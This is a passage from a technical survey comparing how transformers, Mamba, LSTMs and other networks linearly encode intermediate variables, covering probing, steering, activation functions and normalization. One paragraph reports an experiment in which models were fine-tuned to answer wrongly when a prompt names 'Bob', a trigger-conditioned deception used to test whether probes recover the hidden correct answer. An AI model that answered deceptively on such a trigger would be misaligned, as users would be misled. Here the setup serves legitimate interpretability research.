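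Attention stores a key and a value for every earlier position and searches them again at each new position. A recurrent layer compresses all the input so far into a fixed-size state. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) reports that this makes Mamba's memory cache 95% smaller than a transformer's at 1 billion parameters and a context of 8,000 tokens.

An LSTM has gates like those of a GRU, but it keeps a separate memory vector $m_t$:

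$$m_t = f_t \odot m_{t-1} + i_t \odot u_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(m_t).$$

The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ control forgetting, writing and output, and $u_t$ is again the new content. The layer computes all four from the current input and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$, so what it writes can depend nonlinearly on what it already holds.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, give a simplified account of a Mamba block. A short convolution mixes the current position with the few before it to produce a vector $c_t$, which then controls the state:

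$$S_t = F_a(c_t)\,S_{t-1} + F_b(c_t).$$

$F_a$ sets how much of the old state survives and $F_b$ sets what to add. The layer is "selective" because both depend on the input. Neither depends on the layer's own old state, so the update is linear in that state once the inputs are fixed. The block then reads a vector $s_t$ from the state, multiplies it by a gate $g_t$, and adds the result to the vector $r_t$ that entered the block:

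$$r'_t = r_t + W_o(s_t \odot g_t).$$

The bare $r_t$ is a residual connection. RWKV also has residual connections, so comparing Mamba or RWKV with a transformer tests the effect of attention while keeping the residual stream. However, Mamba differs from a transformer in more than attention. A standard Mamba block has no separate MLP, because it mixes information across positions and transforms each vector in one step, and Mamba models usually have about twice as many blocks as transformers of the same size.

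### Tracking a state without attention

Jiang compared four-layer versions of a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2, an LSTM and a GRU on parity, permutations and bracket depth. The LSTM and GRU had residual connections and normalization between layers, so all five networks had a residual stream. The table shows linear probe accuracy for the state on strings of the training length, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and averaged over four training runs.

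| Network | Parity, layer 3 | Parity, layer 4 | Permutations, layer 3 | Permutations, layer 4 | Brackets, layer 1 | Brackets, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 65.9 | 99.9 | 45.5 | 91.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| Mamba | 45.4 | 99.7 | 55.5 | 99.6 | 81.1 | 99.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 43.1 | 99.9 | 44.2 | 94.8 | 82.9 | 99.9 |
| LSTM | 20.3 | 100 | 26.3 | 100 | 73.2 | 99.8 |
| GRU | 81.9 | 100 | 84.1 | 100 | 94.2 | 100 |

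Attention is not necessary for a linearly readable state. Every network ends up with one, and the transformer has the lowest final score.

The networks differ more in how a readable state develops across layers. Jiang reports that on parity and permutations, the transformer builds up this state over several layers, while in Mamba and the LSTM it stays weakly readable until a jump in the last layer. Jiang reports the reverse on brackets, where the transformer has the state after one layer and the others build it more gradually. The averages support this pattern only loosely. Mamba scores higher than the transformer in layer 3 on permutations, and the GRU scores higher than both on two tasks. The transformer's layer-3 score on parity also ranged from 27 to 95 between runs. Jiang tried to turn the pattern into a rule for predicting new tasks, but on each of the three tasks tested, its predictions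 failed for the transformer, Mamba or both.

The transformer has a head start on brackets because nesting depth, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, can be computed from an average. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over the string "(()(", it averages +1, +1, −1 and +1 to get 0.5, and multiplying by the length of 4 gives the depth of 2. All four heads in the transformer's first layer did something close to this, with slightly more weight on recent symbols. Parity is harder because it depends on whether a count is odd, which is not a linear function of the count.

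As in Jiang's erasure experiments, the probed state was the networks' own output, not an intermediate variable. In another of Jiang's experiments, the training target affected probe accuracy much more than attention did. Two groups of networks read the same strings, which contained two types of bracket. One group learned to output the nesting depth and the other the type of the innermost open bracket. Jiang then probed both groups for the type, on test cases where symbol counts and recent symbols gave no clue. In layer 3, a linear probe scored 96% on the transformer and 80% on Mamba if they had learned to output the type, but 54% and 50% if they had learned to output the depth. Chance was 50%. A nonlinear probe did no better on the depth group, so those networks had probably not computed the type at all.

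Pretrained language models are a better test, because nobody had trained them to output either variable. Jiang probed Pythia-1.4B, a transformer, and Mamba-1.4B without further training. At the best layer, a linear probe for the bracket type scored 86% on Pythia and 84% on Mamba. For depth, the scores were 73% on Pythia and 76% on Mamba. The best layers came earlier in Pythia than in Mamba. For the type, they were layer 7 of 24 in Pythia and layer 27 of 49 in Mamba. These scores need a higher baseline than chance, since a probe given only the symbol counts got 75% on the type in the small-model experiment. Still, linear probes could read the variables about equally well from both models.

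Jiang also found that a difference in training can look like an effect of architecture. In a first comparison of the 1.4B models after fine-tuning on depth, Pythia scored near chance on the bracket type and Mamba scored 81%, but the two had not learned their task equally well. When Jiang compared them at similar task accuracy, both scored between 84% and 87%.

### What Mamba's short convolution does

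The short convolution gives Mamba a second way to move information between positions. Wang and colleagues traced its role in induction, a language model's tendency to predict B after A when the tokens A B appeared earlier in the text. They swapped activations between runs on slightly different texts to find which mattered. In Mamba-130M, the convolution in layer 17 gathers A and B at the position just after B and passes them together to the recurrent state. A transformer does this with two attention heads, one that copies each token's predecessor and one that finds the earlier match.

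To test whether small Mamba networks need the convolution, Jiang trained new ones whose convolution covered one position instead of four. This removed only 0.5% of the parameters. Accuracy fell by 12.64 points on permutations and 6.83 points on parity, and it did not change significantly on brackets (a rise of 4.04 points). Permutations depend on the order of the symbols, which may explain why accuracy fell most on that task. But order can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on parity, which doesn't depend on it.

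The drops are in task accuracy, so they don't show whether the convolution affects linear encoding. They were apparently measured on strings of 120 symbols, three times the training length, judging by the intact network's 75.4% on parity, which is close to the 77.3% that Jiang reports for Mamba at that length. The LSTM still got 100% on parity at 120 symbols, compared with 77.3% for Mamba and 66.6% for the transformer, although all three had a nearly perfect linear code at 40. So the choice between attention and recurrence strongly affects how well the computation generalizes to longer strings, even when it makes little difference to the form of the code.

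Networks that combine attention and state-space layers are harder to interpret. In Jiang's four-layer hybrids, probe accuracy in layer 3 averaged 99.95% when the last layer was of one kind and 64.7% when it was of the other. The pattern held in four new training runs but disappeared in six-layer networks.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

Belief states are a cleaner example of an intermediate variable. Suppose a machine moves between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can assign a probability to each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is the belief state. Write $\eta$ for the belief as a row vector and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ for the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while emitting $x$. After seeing $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

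$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1.

For example, a machine emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random digit", and the observer starts with a belief of $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. After 0 then 1, the belief is $(0, 0, 1)$, because only a random digit can follow. After 1 then 0, it is $(1/2, 1/2, 0)$. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the probabilities of later digits differ between the two cases. A good predictor must therefore distinguish the two beliefs, even though its prediction for the next digit is the same.

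In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on symbols from machines like this. For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear regression from the 64 numbers in the final residual vector recovered the fractal, including on the 80% of the data held out from the fit. The pattern vanished when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

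The Mess3 result is striking, but a network that represented only its own output would look similar, because the beliefs in Mess3 have nearly the same geometry as the next-symbol probabilities. A second process, RRXOR, provides stronger evidence because many of its 36 possible beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next digit. In RRXOR, every third digit is the exclusive-or of the two random digits before it. The regression failed on each layer alone but succeeded on all the layers joined together. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between the true beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-digit predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). So the transformer represented the beliefs linearly, but probing one layer at a time would have missed this.

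The architecture did not guarantee this result. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing beliefs linearly. They expected the geometry to appear in trained models that have a residual stream and learn to predict future tokens, with or without attention.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, found the same geometry in LSTMs and other recurrent networks. Besides Mess3, they used two processes that no finite-state hidden Markov model can generate, but that can be predicted using a belief vector with a few dimensions. A linear map plus a constant recovered these beliefs from both the transformers and the LSTMs. Networks with random weights gave a much worse fit, so training had produced the geometry. Standard LSTMs have no residual connections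 between layers, so the residual stream is probably unnecessary here too. But these experiments only read the beliefs and did not test whether changing them would change the predictions.

### When a network fails to compute the variable

Another comparison appears to contradict this. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, built what they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks for which the correct probabilities are known exactly and there are too many cases to memorize. They trained several architectures on three such tasks:

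- In the mapping task, each sequence reveals a new random one-to-one mapping of 20 numbers, one pair at a time. The network must rule out outputs that have already appeared.
- In the hidden-state task, each sequence comes from a new machine with five hidden states, whose transition and emission probabilities appear at the start.
- In the recall task, the network reads 16 pairs of symbols and must then return the partner of a given symbol. (The results section gives 64 pairs for the transformer.)

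For the first two tasks, the table shows the average error in the network's uncertainty, measured in bits of entropy.

| Network | Mapping (error, bits) | Hidden state (error, bits) | Recall (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

On the hidden-state task, Mamba's final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, and positions within a cluster reflected how certain the belief was. The LSTM's activations lay almost on a line, with 92.3% of their variance along a single direction, compared with 21.9% for Mamba. A linear probe on Mamba's activations explained 40% of the variance in the correct entropy, while a probe on the LSTM's explained 0.4%.

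The LSTM didn't solve the task. Its error was as large as that of the MLP, which has neither attention nor recurrence. It therefore seems not to have computed the beliefs, so its activations can't show whether it would have encoded them linearly. The same applies to recall, where 0.5% is about what guessing among 256 possible answers would give. Mamba could do the task but needed 30 passes through the data, while the transformer was perfect after 12.

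The entropy probe is also a poor test of whether a network represents beliefs linearly. With two hidden states, the beliefs $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ both have an entropy of 0.47 bits, while $(0.5, 0.5)$ has 1 bit. No weighted sum of the two probabilities can be low at both ends and high in the middle, so a network could encode its beliefs perfectly linearly and still score badly on this probe. The five clusters are better evidence for Mamba, although they come from a plot, not a probe for the beliefs themselves.

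Agarwal and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to "fixed gating", which they say can't compare content across positions. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because an LSTM's gates do change with the input, and the researchers limit the claim to their own training method. The nine-layer LSTMs may also have lacked skip connections, since the paper mentions residual connections in the transformers and MLPs but gives only the depth and width of the LSTMs. If so, the LSTMs and transformers differed in more than how they move information between positions.

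A difference in tasks probably explains the contrast with the LSTMs that did learn belief states. Riechers and colleagues used the same process in every sequence, so a network could store the matrices $T^{(x)}$ in its weights. In the wind tunnel, the network has to read new matrices from the start of each sequence and multiply its belief by them, which is a harder computation.

Agarwal and colleagues also removed parts of their transformers. On the mapping task, deleting any one layer raised the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. For the hidden-state task, they trained a version without attention in the top two layers. At the training length of 20 steps, its error was tiny, at 0.0016 bits, though the full transformer's was only 0.000075. At 50 steps, its error rose to 1.79 bits, compared with 0.029 for the full transformer,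 which is a different model from the one in the table. Attention in the top two layers was therefore important for tracking beliefs over longer sequences. These tests measured predictions, not whether the beliefs stayed linear, and none of them removed only the residual connections or only the normalization.

### Steering and probing language models without attention

Results from much larger models support the same conclusion. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) applied tools designed for transformers to Mamba and RWKV. To steer a model, they averaged its activations separately over examples with and without some behaviour, such as making up facts, and added the difference between the averages to the residual stream. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba-2.8B and 0.2 in BTLM-3B, a transformer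 trained on the same data. The effects were modest in both models, and steering had almost no effect on flattery. The 7-billion-parameter RWKV responded less strongly than Llama-2-7B but more consistently.

Paulo and colleagues also trained a "tuned lens", a linear map for each layer that converts its activations into a prediction of the next token. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth. They point out that the lens requires only residual blocks with normalization at their input, which all these models have. The lens's success therefore shows that attention isn't needed, but not whether the residual stream is needed.

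In their most relevant experiment, they fine-tuned models to give wrong answers when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correct answers when it contained "Alice". The correct answer is therefore an intermediate variable in the Bob prompts. The researchers trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A logistic regression scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer, and a simpler probe based on differences between averages scored 0.78 and 0.75. Linear probes could thus read the correct answer from Mamba at least as well as from the transformer, though they were not close to perfect on either.

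Wang and colleagues compared features without choosing them in advance. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, on Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. For every Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens. The average best correlation was 0.681, compared with 0.725 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds and 0.806 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture lowered the correlation by only 0.044 more than changing the seed did.

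That is a small difference, but the best-matched features were mostly simple ones, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. Matches were weaker for complex features, which are more likely to include intermediate variables. A sparse autoencoder also assumes that features are directions, so the method could not have detected a nonlinear code in either model.

### Similar codes, different paths through the layers

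*A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) compares how activations change across the layers of two transformers and two Mamba models, each with about 2.7 billion parameters. In the transformers, a token's vectors in neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to 1 until close to the final layer. In Mamba-2, the similarity stayed between 0.2 and 0.4 for most of the network, and in Mamba it sometimes fell to zero.

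Such low values are surprising in a network with residual connections. If a block adds a vector at right angles to the stream, a similarity of 0.3 requires the stream to become 3.3 times as long. Fifty such blocks would make it about $10^{26}$ times as long. So either the blocks cancel much of what they receive, or the recorded vectors were not the full residual stream. The second is a real concern with Mamba, whose code returns the stream in two parts, as Jiang warned. If the measurements are right, a residual connection does not guarantee that directions stay the same from layer to layer.

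Hoang and colleagues also trained linear probes at each layer to find which document or key-value pair in a long prompt held the answer to a question. This location is another good intermediate variable, since the model has to output the answer and not its location. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers of both kinds of model and fell towards the output. The table gives the percentage accuracy at the best layer, calculated by adding the reported drop from the peak to the reported accuracy at the last layer.

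| Model | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B (transformer) | 99.6 | 89.4 | 78.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B (transformer) | 99.7 | 86.3 | 76.3 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.4 | 74.2 | 55.7 |
| Mamba2-2.7B | 99.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |

With short prompts, probes read the location almost perfectly in all four models. Longer prompts contain more possible locations, so accuracy falls in every model, but much further in the Mamba models. The fixed size of Mamba's state is a more likely reason than a nonlinear code. The state can't hold every item in a long prompt, while attention can retrieve the relevant one. If the absence of attention made the code nonlinear, accuracy should have been low on short prompts too.

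## What do MLPs and their activation functions contribute?

A network may need its MLPs to compute an intermediate variable, and the MLPs may also affect whether that variable lies along one consistent direction.

### Why something nonlinear has to happen first

A stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, because $W_2(W_1x) = (W_2W_1)x$. A linear probe on any of these layers can therefore recover only what a linear probe on the input could recover. A linear probe on the input is enough for some intermediate variables, such as bracket depth or which Othello squares are empty.

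Other variables are nonlinear functions of their inputs. In Othello, for example, a disc's colour is the product of its ownership $s$ and the turn $t$. If the activations carry only $s$ and $t$, a nonlinear operation must combine them before a linear probe can read the colour.

It doesn't have to be an MLP. Suppose a position can attend only to itself and to one fixed extra token. Its query carries $s$ and its own key carries $t$, scaled so that their match is $2st$, while its match with the extra token is always 0. The softmax then gives the position itself a weight of

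$$\frac{e^{2st}}{e^{2st} + 1},$$

which is 0.88 for a black disc and 0.12 for a white one. If the head copies a 1 from the position itself and a 0 from the extra token, its output equals this weight, and a linear probe can read the disc's colour with a cutoff at 0.5. One attention head has computed an exclusive-or.

### Replacing MLPs with attention heads

This trick works for whole MLP layers, as Huben and Morris (2023) prove in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*. Their proof uses the activation function SiLU, defined as $x\,\sigma(x)$ with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. To imitate a neuron whose input is $x$, a head does the following:

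1. It lets each position attend only to itself, with a score of 0, and to a "bias token", with a score of $-x$.
2. The softmax turns these scores into weights of $\sigma(x)$ and $\sigma(-x)$.
3. The head copies $x$ from the position itself and 0 from the bias token, so the weighted average is $x\,\sigma(x)$, which is SiLU.
4. It writes the result along the neuron's output direction.

An MLP with 2,048 neurons, like those in Othello-GPT, therefore becomes 2,048 attention heads. The conversion is exact for SiLU. For GELU, the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(1.702x)/1.702$ is within 0.0203 of the true value everywhere, and for ReLU the error can be made arbitrarily small.

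If every MLP in a transformer is converted this way, the residual stream stays the same apart from one extra coordinate, so linear probes that worked on the original network will also work on the converted one. There should therefore be an attention-only version of Othello-GPT from which a linear probe can decode the board, apart from small errors caused by approximating GELU.

The construction is artificial, though. It needs an unusual rule about which positions can attend to each other. Huben and Morris show how to build this rule into the weights instead, but they warn that the resulting network would train poorly. The construction also needs skip connections, or the first converted layer would erase the marker that identifies the bias token. The proof also assumes that normalization doesn't change the extra coordinate, but ordinary LayerNorm would rescale it. Huben and Morris didn't train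 such a network, so their proof doesn't show that training would find these weights.

Stacks of attention layers can create directions outside the span of the original token vectors, contrary to Cirrincione's claim that only MLPs can and that they are therefore irreplaceable. The construction above is one example. Cirrincione also proves that attention with skip connections generally raises the rank of the activation matrix, which requires new directions.

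The same paper also makes a weaker claim, that attention produces nonlinear features less efficiently than MLPs, arguing that attention layers respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. But so does any smooth function, including an MLP with GELU, so this can't show which is more efficient. The claim may still be right for typical MLPs. BERT-base has 12 attention heads per layer and would need 3,072 more to replace each MLP. The number of parameters would barely change, since each new head stores only two vectors, as a neuron does, but the network would have to compute thousands of extra attention patterns. For a product such as $s \cdot t$, however, one head is enough, while a ReLU layer needs two neurons.

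Results from trained networks also suggest that at least some variables can be represented linearly without separate MLPs. Mamba has none, and linear probes work about as well on it as on transformers. The next section describes a small transformer without MLPs that learns to linearly encode whether a statement is true.

### What tanh and ReLU networks keep

The choice of activation function can change a representation even when it doesn't change what the network can compute. *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) demonstrates this with networks that have one hidden layer, trained to sort noisy points from four randomly placed clusters into two classes of two clusters each. Some networks used ReLU and others tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1.

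A linear classifier could read the class from the hidden layer of both the tanh and the ReLU networks. The tanh networks mostly kept the class and lost other differences between the four clusters, while the ReLU networks kept more of the clusters' original arrangement. During training, other ways of dividing the clusters into two pairs became harder to read from the tanh networks and easier to read from the ReLU networks. The tanh networks also scored higher on parallelism, another name for the abstraction score.

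The reason is how training changes a neuron's weights $w$. Each input $x_i$ changes them by an amount proportional to $f'(w \cdot x_i)$, the slope of the activation function at the neuron's current pre-activation. For example, a neuron that should respond to two clusters of the same class might have a pre-activation of 2 for the first and −0.2 for the second.

| Activation function | Slope at 2 | Slope at −0.2 |
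|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| tanh | 0.07 | 0.96 |

The ReLU neuron learns only from the cluster it already responds to, so it specializes in that cluster. The tanh neuron learns almost 14 times as much from the other cluster as from the one it already responds to, which evens out its responses until it represents the whole class.

To check this explanation, Alleman and colleagues capped ReLU at 1, so it levels off at both ends. The networks then behaved almost exactly like tanh networks, even though the capped function remains lopsided around zero. Shifting ReLU sideways to make it linear around zero had only a modest effect. The difference between tanh and ReLU also appeared in networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers and in convolutional networks trained on photographs, though its size varied. It shrank when the inputs were very noisy, because tanh networks trained on them came to resemble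 ReLU networks.

GELU and SiLU, the usual activation functions in transformers, level off only on the negative side, so by this explanation they should behave like ReLU. Tanh networks tend to discard information the targets don't require, while ReLU networks keep more of it, though less neatly arranged. Keeping more may be an advantage for intermediate variables, which by definition are not among the targets. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the extra distinctions that the ReLU networks kept were properties of the input, not results of an intermediate calculation.

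### Readable but not parallel

When the class was an exclusive-or of two input variables, the parallelism score was low with both activation functions. Othello colours show how this can happen even when a probe works perfectly. Take a hidden layer of two ReLU neurons that receive $s + t$ and $-(s+t)$:

| Player to move | Black disc | White disc | Black minus white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black ($t = 1$) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
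| White ($t = -1$) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

A linear probe that adds the two entries gets 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one. But the direction from white to black on black's turns is perpendicular to the direction on white's turns, so the abstraction score for colour is 0. The MLP's second matrix can add the two entries and write the sum along a single direction, which raises the score from 0 in the hidden layer to 1 in the MLP's output.

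### The theory for ReLU networks

Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of the difference between tanh and ReLU, using very wide networks with one hidden layer and two binary variables, such as an object's shape and colour. They replace tanh with erf, a similar S-shaped function that is easier to analyse. With erf, the final abstraction score is close to that of a linear network, in which the directions encoding shape for each colour become perfectly parallel if the targets encode shape cleanly.

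With ReLU, clean targets don't guarantee a score of 1. The score also depends on how strongly the inputs encode the combination of shape and colour relative to how strongly they encode shape itself, measured as a ratio of variances. If this ratio is at most 1, the score is still 1, but it falls as the ratio rises further. By the paper's formula, a ratio of 2.7 gives a score of 0.2 and a ratio of 6.5 gives −0.33. A linear network would score 1 in all these cases.

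Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor $\omega$ instead of setting them to zero, lies in between. The score reaches 1 as long as the ratio is no more than

$$1 + \frac{4\omega}{(1-\omega)^2},$$

which is 2.25 for $\omega = 0.2$ and 9 for $\omega = 0.5$.

This agrees with the finding that ReLU networks follow their inputs more and their targets less. But the two explanations differ somewhat. The theory for erf is most accurate when the neurons' inputs are small and the function hardly levels off, whereas in the experiments with capped ReLU, levelling off at both ends was what mattered. Yang and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that ReLU-like functions suit next-token prediction partly because of this dependence on inputs, since the targets there are noisy but the inputs have a lot of structure.

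### Why activations are less parallel than preactivations

Their most general result compares the numbers that enter the activation function (the preactivations) with those that come out (the activations). At any point in training,

$$\alpha_{\text{activations}} = A \cdot \alpha_{\text{preactivations}}, \qquad 0 \le A \le 1.$$

According to the attenuation law, the activation function can only move the abstraction score towards zero. The proof covers erf and leaky ReLU, including ordinary ReLU, in the limit of infinite width and for two variables with a symmetrical arrangement of examples.

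Othello again gives a simple case. Take a very wide ReLU layer with random weights, whose input carries ownership and turn with equal strength along two directions at right angles. The preactivations are a linear function of the input, so the score for ownership is 1. To get the score for the activations, we need the dot products between the activation vectors for different states. Scaled so that a state's dot product with itself is 1, they are $1/\pi$ for two states that differ in either ownership or turn and 0 for two states that differ in both. The direction from "yours" to "mine" on black's turns and the one on white's turns then have a dot product of $2/\pi$ and a squared length of $2 - 2/\pi$ each, so

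$$\alpha = \frac{2/\pi}{2 - 2/\pi} = \frac{1}{\pi - 1} \approx 0.47.$$

The score for ownership falls by more than half. For colour, one of the two directions reverses, so the score rises from −1 to −0.47. A linear probe couldn't read colour from the preactivations because the two colour directions were exactly opposite and cancelled out. They no longer cancel in the activations, so a linear probe can read colour there. The activation function therefore makes colour readable at the expense of parallelism for ownership.

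This trade-off applies to any layer. If the ownership direction has the same length and angle on every turn, black and white discs have the same average activations, and no linear probe can tell them apart.

### Removing an activation function from a trained model

If activation functions make codes less parallel, removing one should make them more parallel. Yang and colleagues tested this on two pretrained transformers without retraining them.

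The first was DINOv3 ViT-L/16, an image model with 24 blocks. They showed it 4,000 images of red and blue cubes and spheres. They replaced the MLP's GELU with the identity function in one block at a time, leaving the other blocks unchanged, and measured the abstraction score for shape in the residual stream right after that block. The score rose or stayed the same in every block.

The second was the language model Gemma 4 E2B, which has 35 blocks. The researchers changed only the last block and measured the final residual stream. Gemma's MLPs are gated, meaning they multiply a linear function of the input by an activation function applied to another linear function of the input. The researchers made only the activation function linear, so the MLP presumably still multiplied two linear functions and remained nonlinear.

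The variable was the language of a word. The first test used 80 pairs of words with the same meaning, such as "water" and "agua", for each of 18 language pairs. It measured how parallel the differences between the two words' vectors were across the 80 pairs. The second test trained a linear probe on 40 of the word pairs to identify the language and evaluated it on the other 40.

| Average over 18 language pairs | Original | Linear activation in last block |
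|---|---|---|
| Abstraction score | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Probe accuracy on new words | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The abstraction score rose for all 18 language pairs, and probe accuracy rose or stayed the same for 17. These effects are consistent but small. Each probe was tested on 80 words, so the average gain in accuracy equals less than one word per language pair. The only decrease, from 85.0% to 83.8% for French and Spanish, equals one word. Fifteen of the 18 pairs include English, so the pairs aren't independent tests.

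The experiments also test the law only indirectly, because the law compares an activation function's input with its output, while these measurements come from the residual stream, after the MLP's second matrix and the skip connection. Making one activation function linear is harmless only if the model has already computed the variable somewhere else. Without any activation functions, the model might have no shape or language direction to improve.

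### Where in a block do probes work best?

*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in image models, linear probes usually work better after the activation function than before it, although the attenuation law might seem to imply the reverse. The paper covers more than 144,000 tests of linear probes at eight places in each block, on 15 image models and nine language models.

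The image experiments covered 18 datasets, which gave 270 combinations of model and dataset. Probing worked best on the MLP's activations in 64.8% of these combinations, on the normalized input to the MLP in 9.3%, and on the residual stream after the block in 5.9%. The preactivations were best in only one combination (0.4%). The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, in the last block of four models with 307 million parameters each.

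| Model | Preactivations | Activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 64.3 | 68.2 | 66.0 |
| DINOv2 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| DINOv3 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| AIMv2 | 78.5 | 80.2 | 79.4 |

The width of an MLP's hidden layer doesn't explain why probes did better on its activations than on the residual stream. The hidden layer is usually wider, which could by itself help a probe, but the preactivations are just as wide as the activations, and probes did worse on them than on the residual stream. This comparison is less direct in AIMv2, because its activations include the product with a gate. In the last block of a smaller ViT, however, probes did worse on the activations (55.2% accuracy) than on the residual stream (61.8%).

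Linear probes do badly on the preactivations because these are a linear function of the MLP's normalized input. A linear probe can't decode anything from them that it couldn't decode from that input. The activations contain new, nonlinear features, so a linear probe on them is in effect a nonlinear probe on the MLP's input, with a hidden layer that the model has already trained.

Odonnat and colleagues averaged the vectors over all patches of an image before probing, which may add to the advantage. If a ReLU neuron's preactivations are 3 and −3 on the two patches of one image and 0 and 0 on those of another, both images have an average preactivation of 0, but their average activations are 1.5 and 0, so a probe can distinguish them.

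These results are consistent with the attenuation law, because accuracy and parallelism measure different things. In the wide ReLU layer above, the score for ownership falls from 1 to 0.47. If the classes are as well separated as in the earlier probe-transfer example, a probe trained on black's turns and tested on white's would then make about 17.5% errors instead of 2.3%. A probe trained on both players' turns need not lose any accuracy on ownership, and it can now learn colour as well. Most of the image tests were like this second case, with training and test images from the same source. The researchers also trained probes on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones, which is closer to a test of transfer. For those tests, however, they reported the gain from the best place overall and did not compare activations with preactivations.

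In the language models, by contrast, the best place to probe was always before the MLP's activation function. It was the normalized input to the MLP in eight of the nine models and the preactivations in the ninth. Probing the normalized input 60% of the way through the network gave an average accuracy 2.4 percentage points higher than probing the final residual stream, and about 1.9 points higher than probing the residual stream at the same depth.

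This fits the small gain in Gemma 4, but the law may not be the reason. The language probes were trained on only 8 to 16 examples per label, for at most 100 steps. For the image models, every feature was rescaled before the probe was trained, but the procedure described for the language models has no such step. The normalized input may have done well partly because its numbers were already on a convenient scale.

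## When is normalization needed?

Normalization divides a vector by its length (or by its standard deviation, in LayerNorm). This is nonlinear because doubling the input doesn't double the output. In a network without MLPs, normalization may therefore be what makes a variable linearly readable. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer in which normalization does this. The intermediate variable is whether a statement is true, which linear probes can often read from large language models.

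### A small world of true and false statements

Each training example is a sequence of four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$. The tokens $x$ and $x'$ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, such as "Paris". Every subject $x$ has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise both are random.

No token indicates whether the first statement is true, but knowing this helps to predict $y'$, which is $g(x')$ if the statement is true and a uniformly random attribute if it is false. If there are many attributes, this knowledge reduces the prediction loss on the last token by up to 1 bit when $\rho = 0.5$ and up to 0.08 bits when $\rho = 0.99$. The data are based on the assumption that false statements tend to occur together. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this on annotated news articles and found that two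 events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance.

The model has one attention layer, which gives equal weight to the current position and all earlier ones, and no MLP. Let $e_z$ be the embedding of token $z$ and $p_t$ the embedding of position $t$. The model computes

$$v_t = e_{z_t} + p_t + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s \le t} W(e_{z_s} + p_s), \qquad \text{scores} = U\,\frac{v_t}{\|v_t\|}.$$

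The embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. So are the output directions $u_z$, along which $U$ reads the score for each token $z$. Training changes only the value matrix $W$. Apart from terms that depend on position, the trained matrix has the structure

$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y,$$

where all four coefficients are positive and $g^{-1}(y)$ is the subject that $y$ belongs to. A subject thus promotes its correct attribute and subtracts itself. An attribute adds the subject it belongs to and lowers its own score.

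### Why a linear probe fails before normalization

At the attribute $y$, the vector before normalization is the sum of a term that depends only on $x$, a term that depends only on $y$, and a constant. Any linear score therefore has the form

$$f(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c.$$

Take two true statements, $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, and swap their attributes to make two false ones. Then

$$f(x_1,y_1) + f(x_2,y_2) = f(x_1,y_2) + f(x_2,y_1),$$

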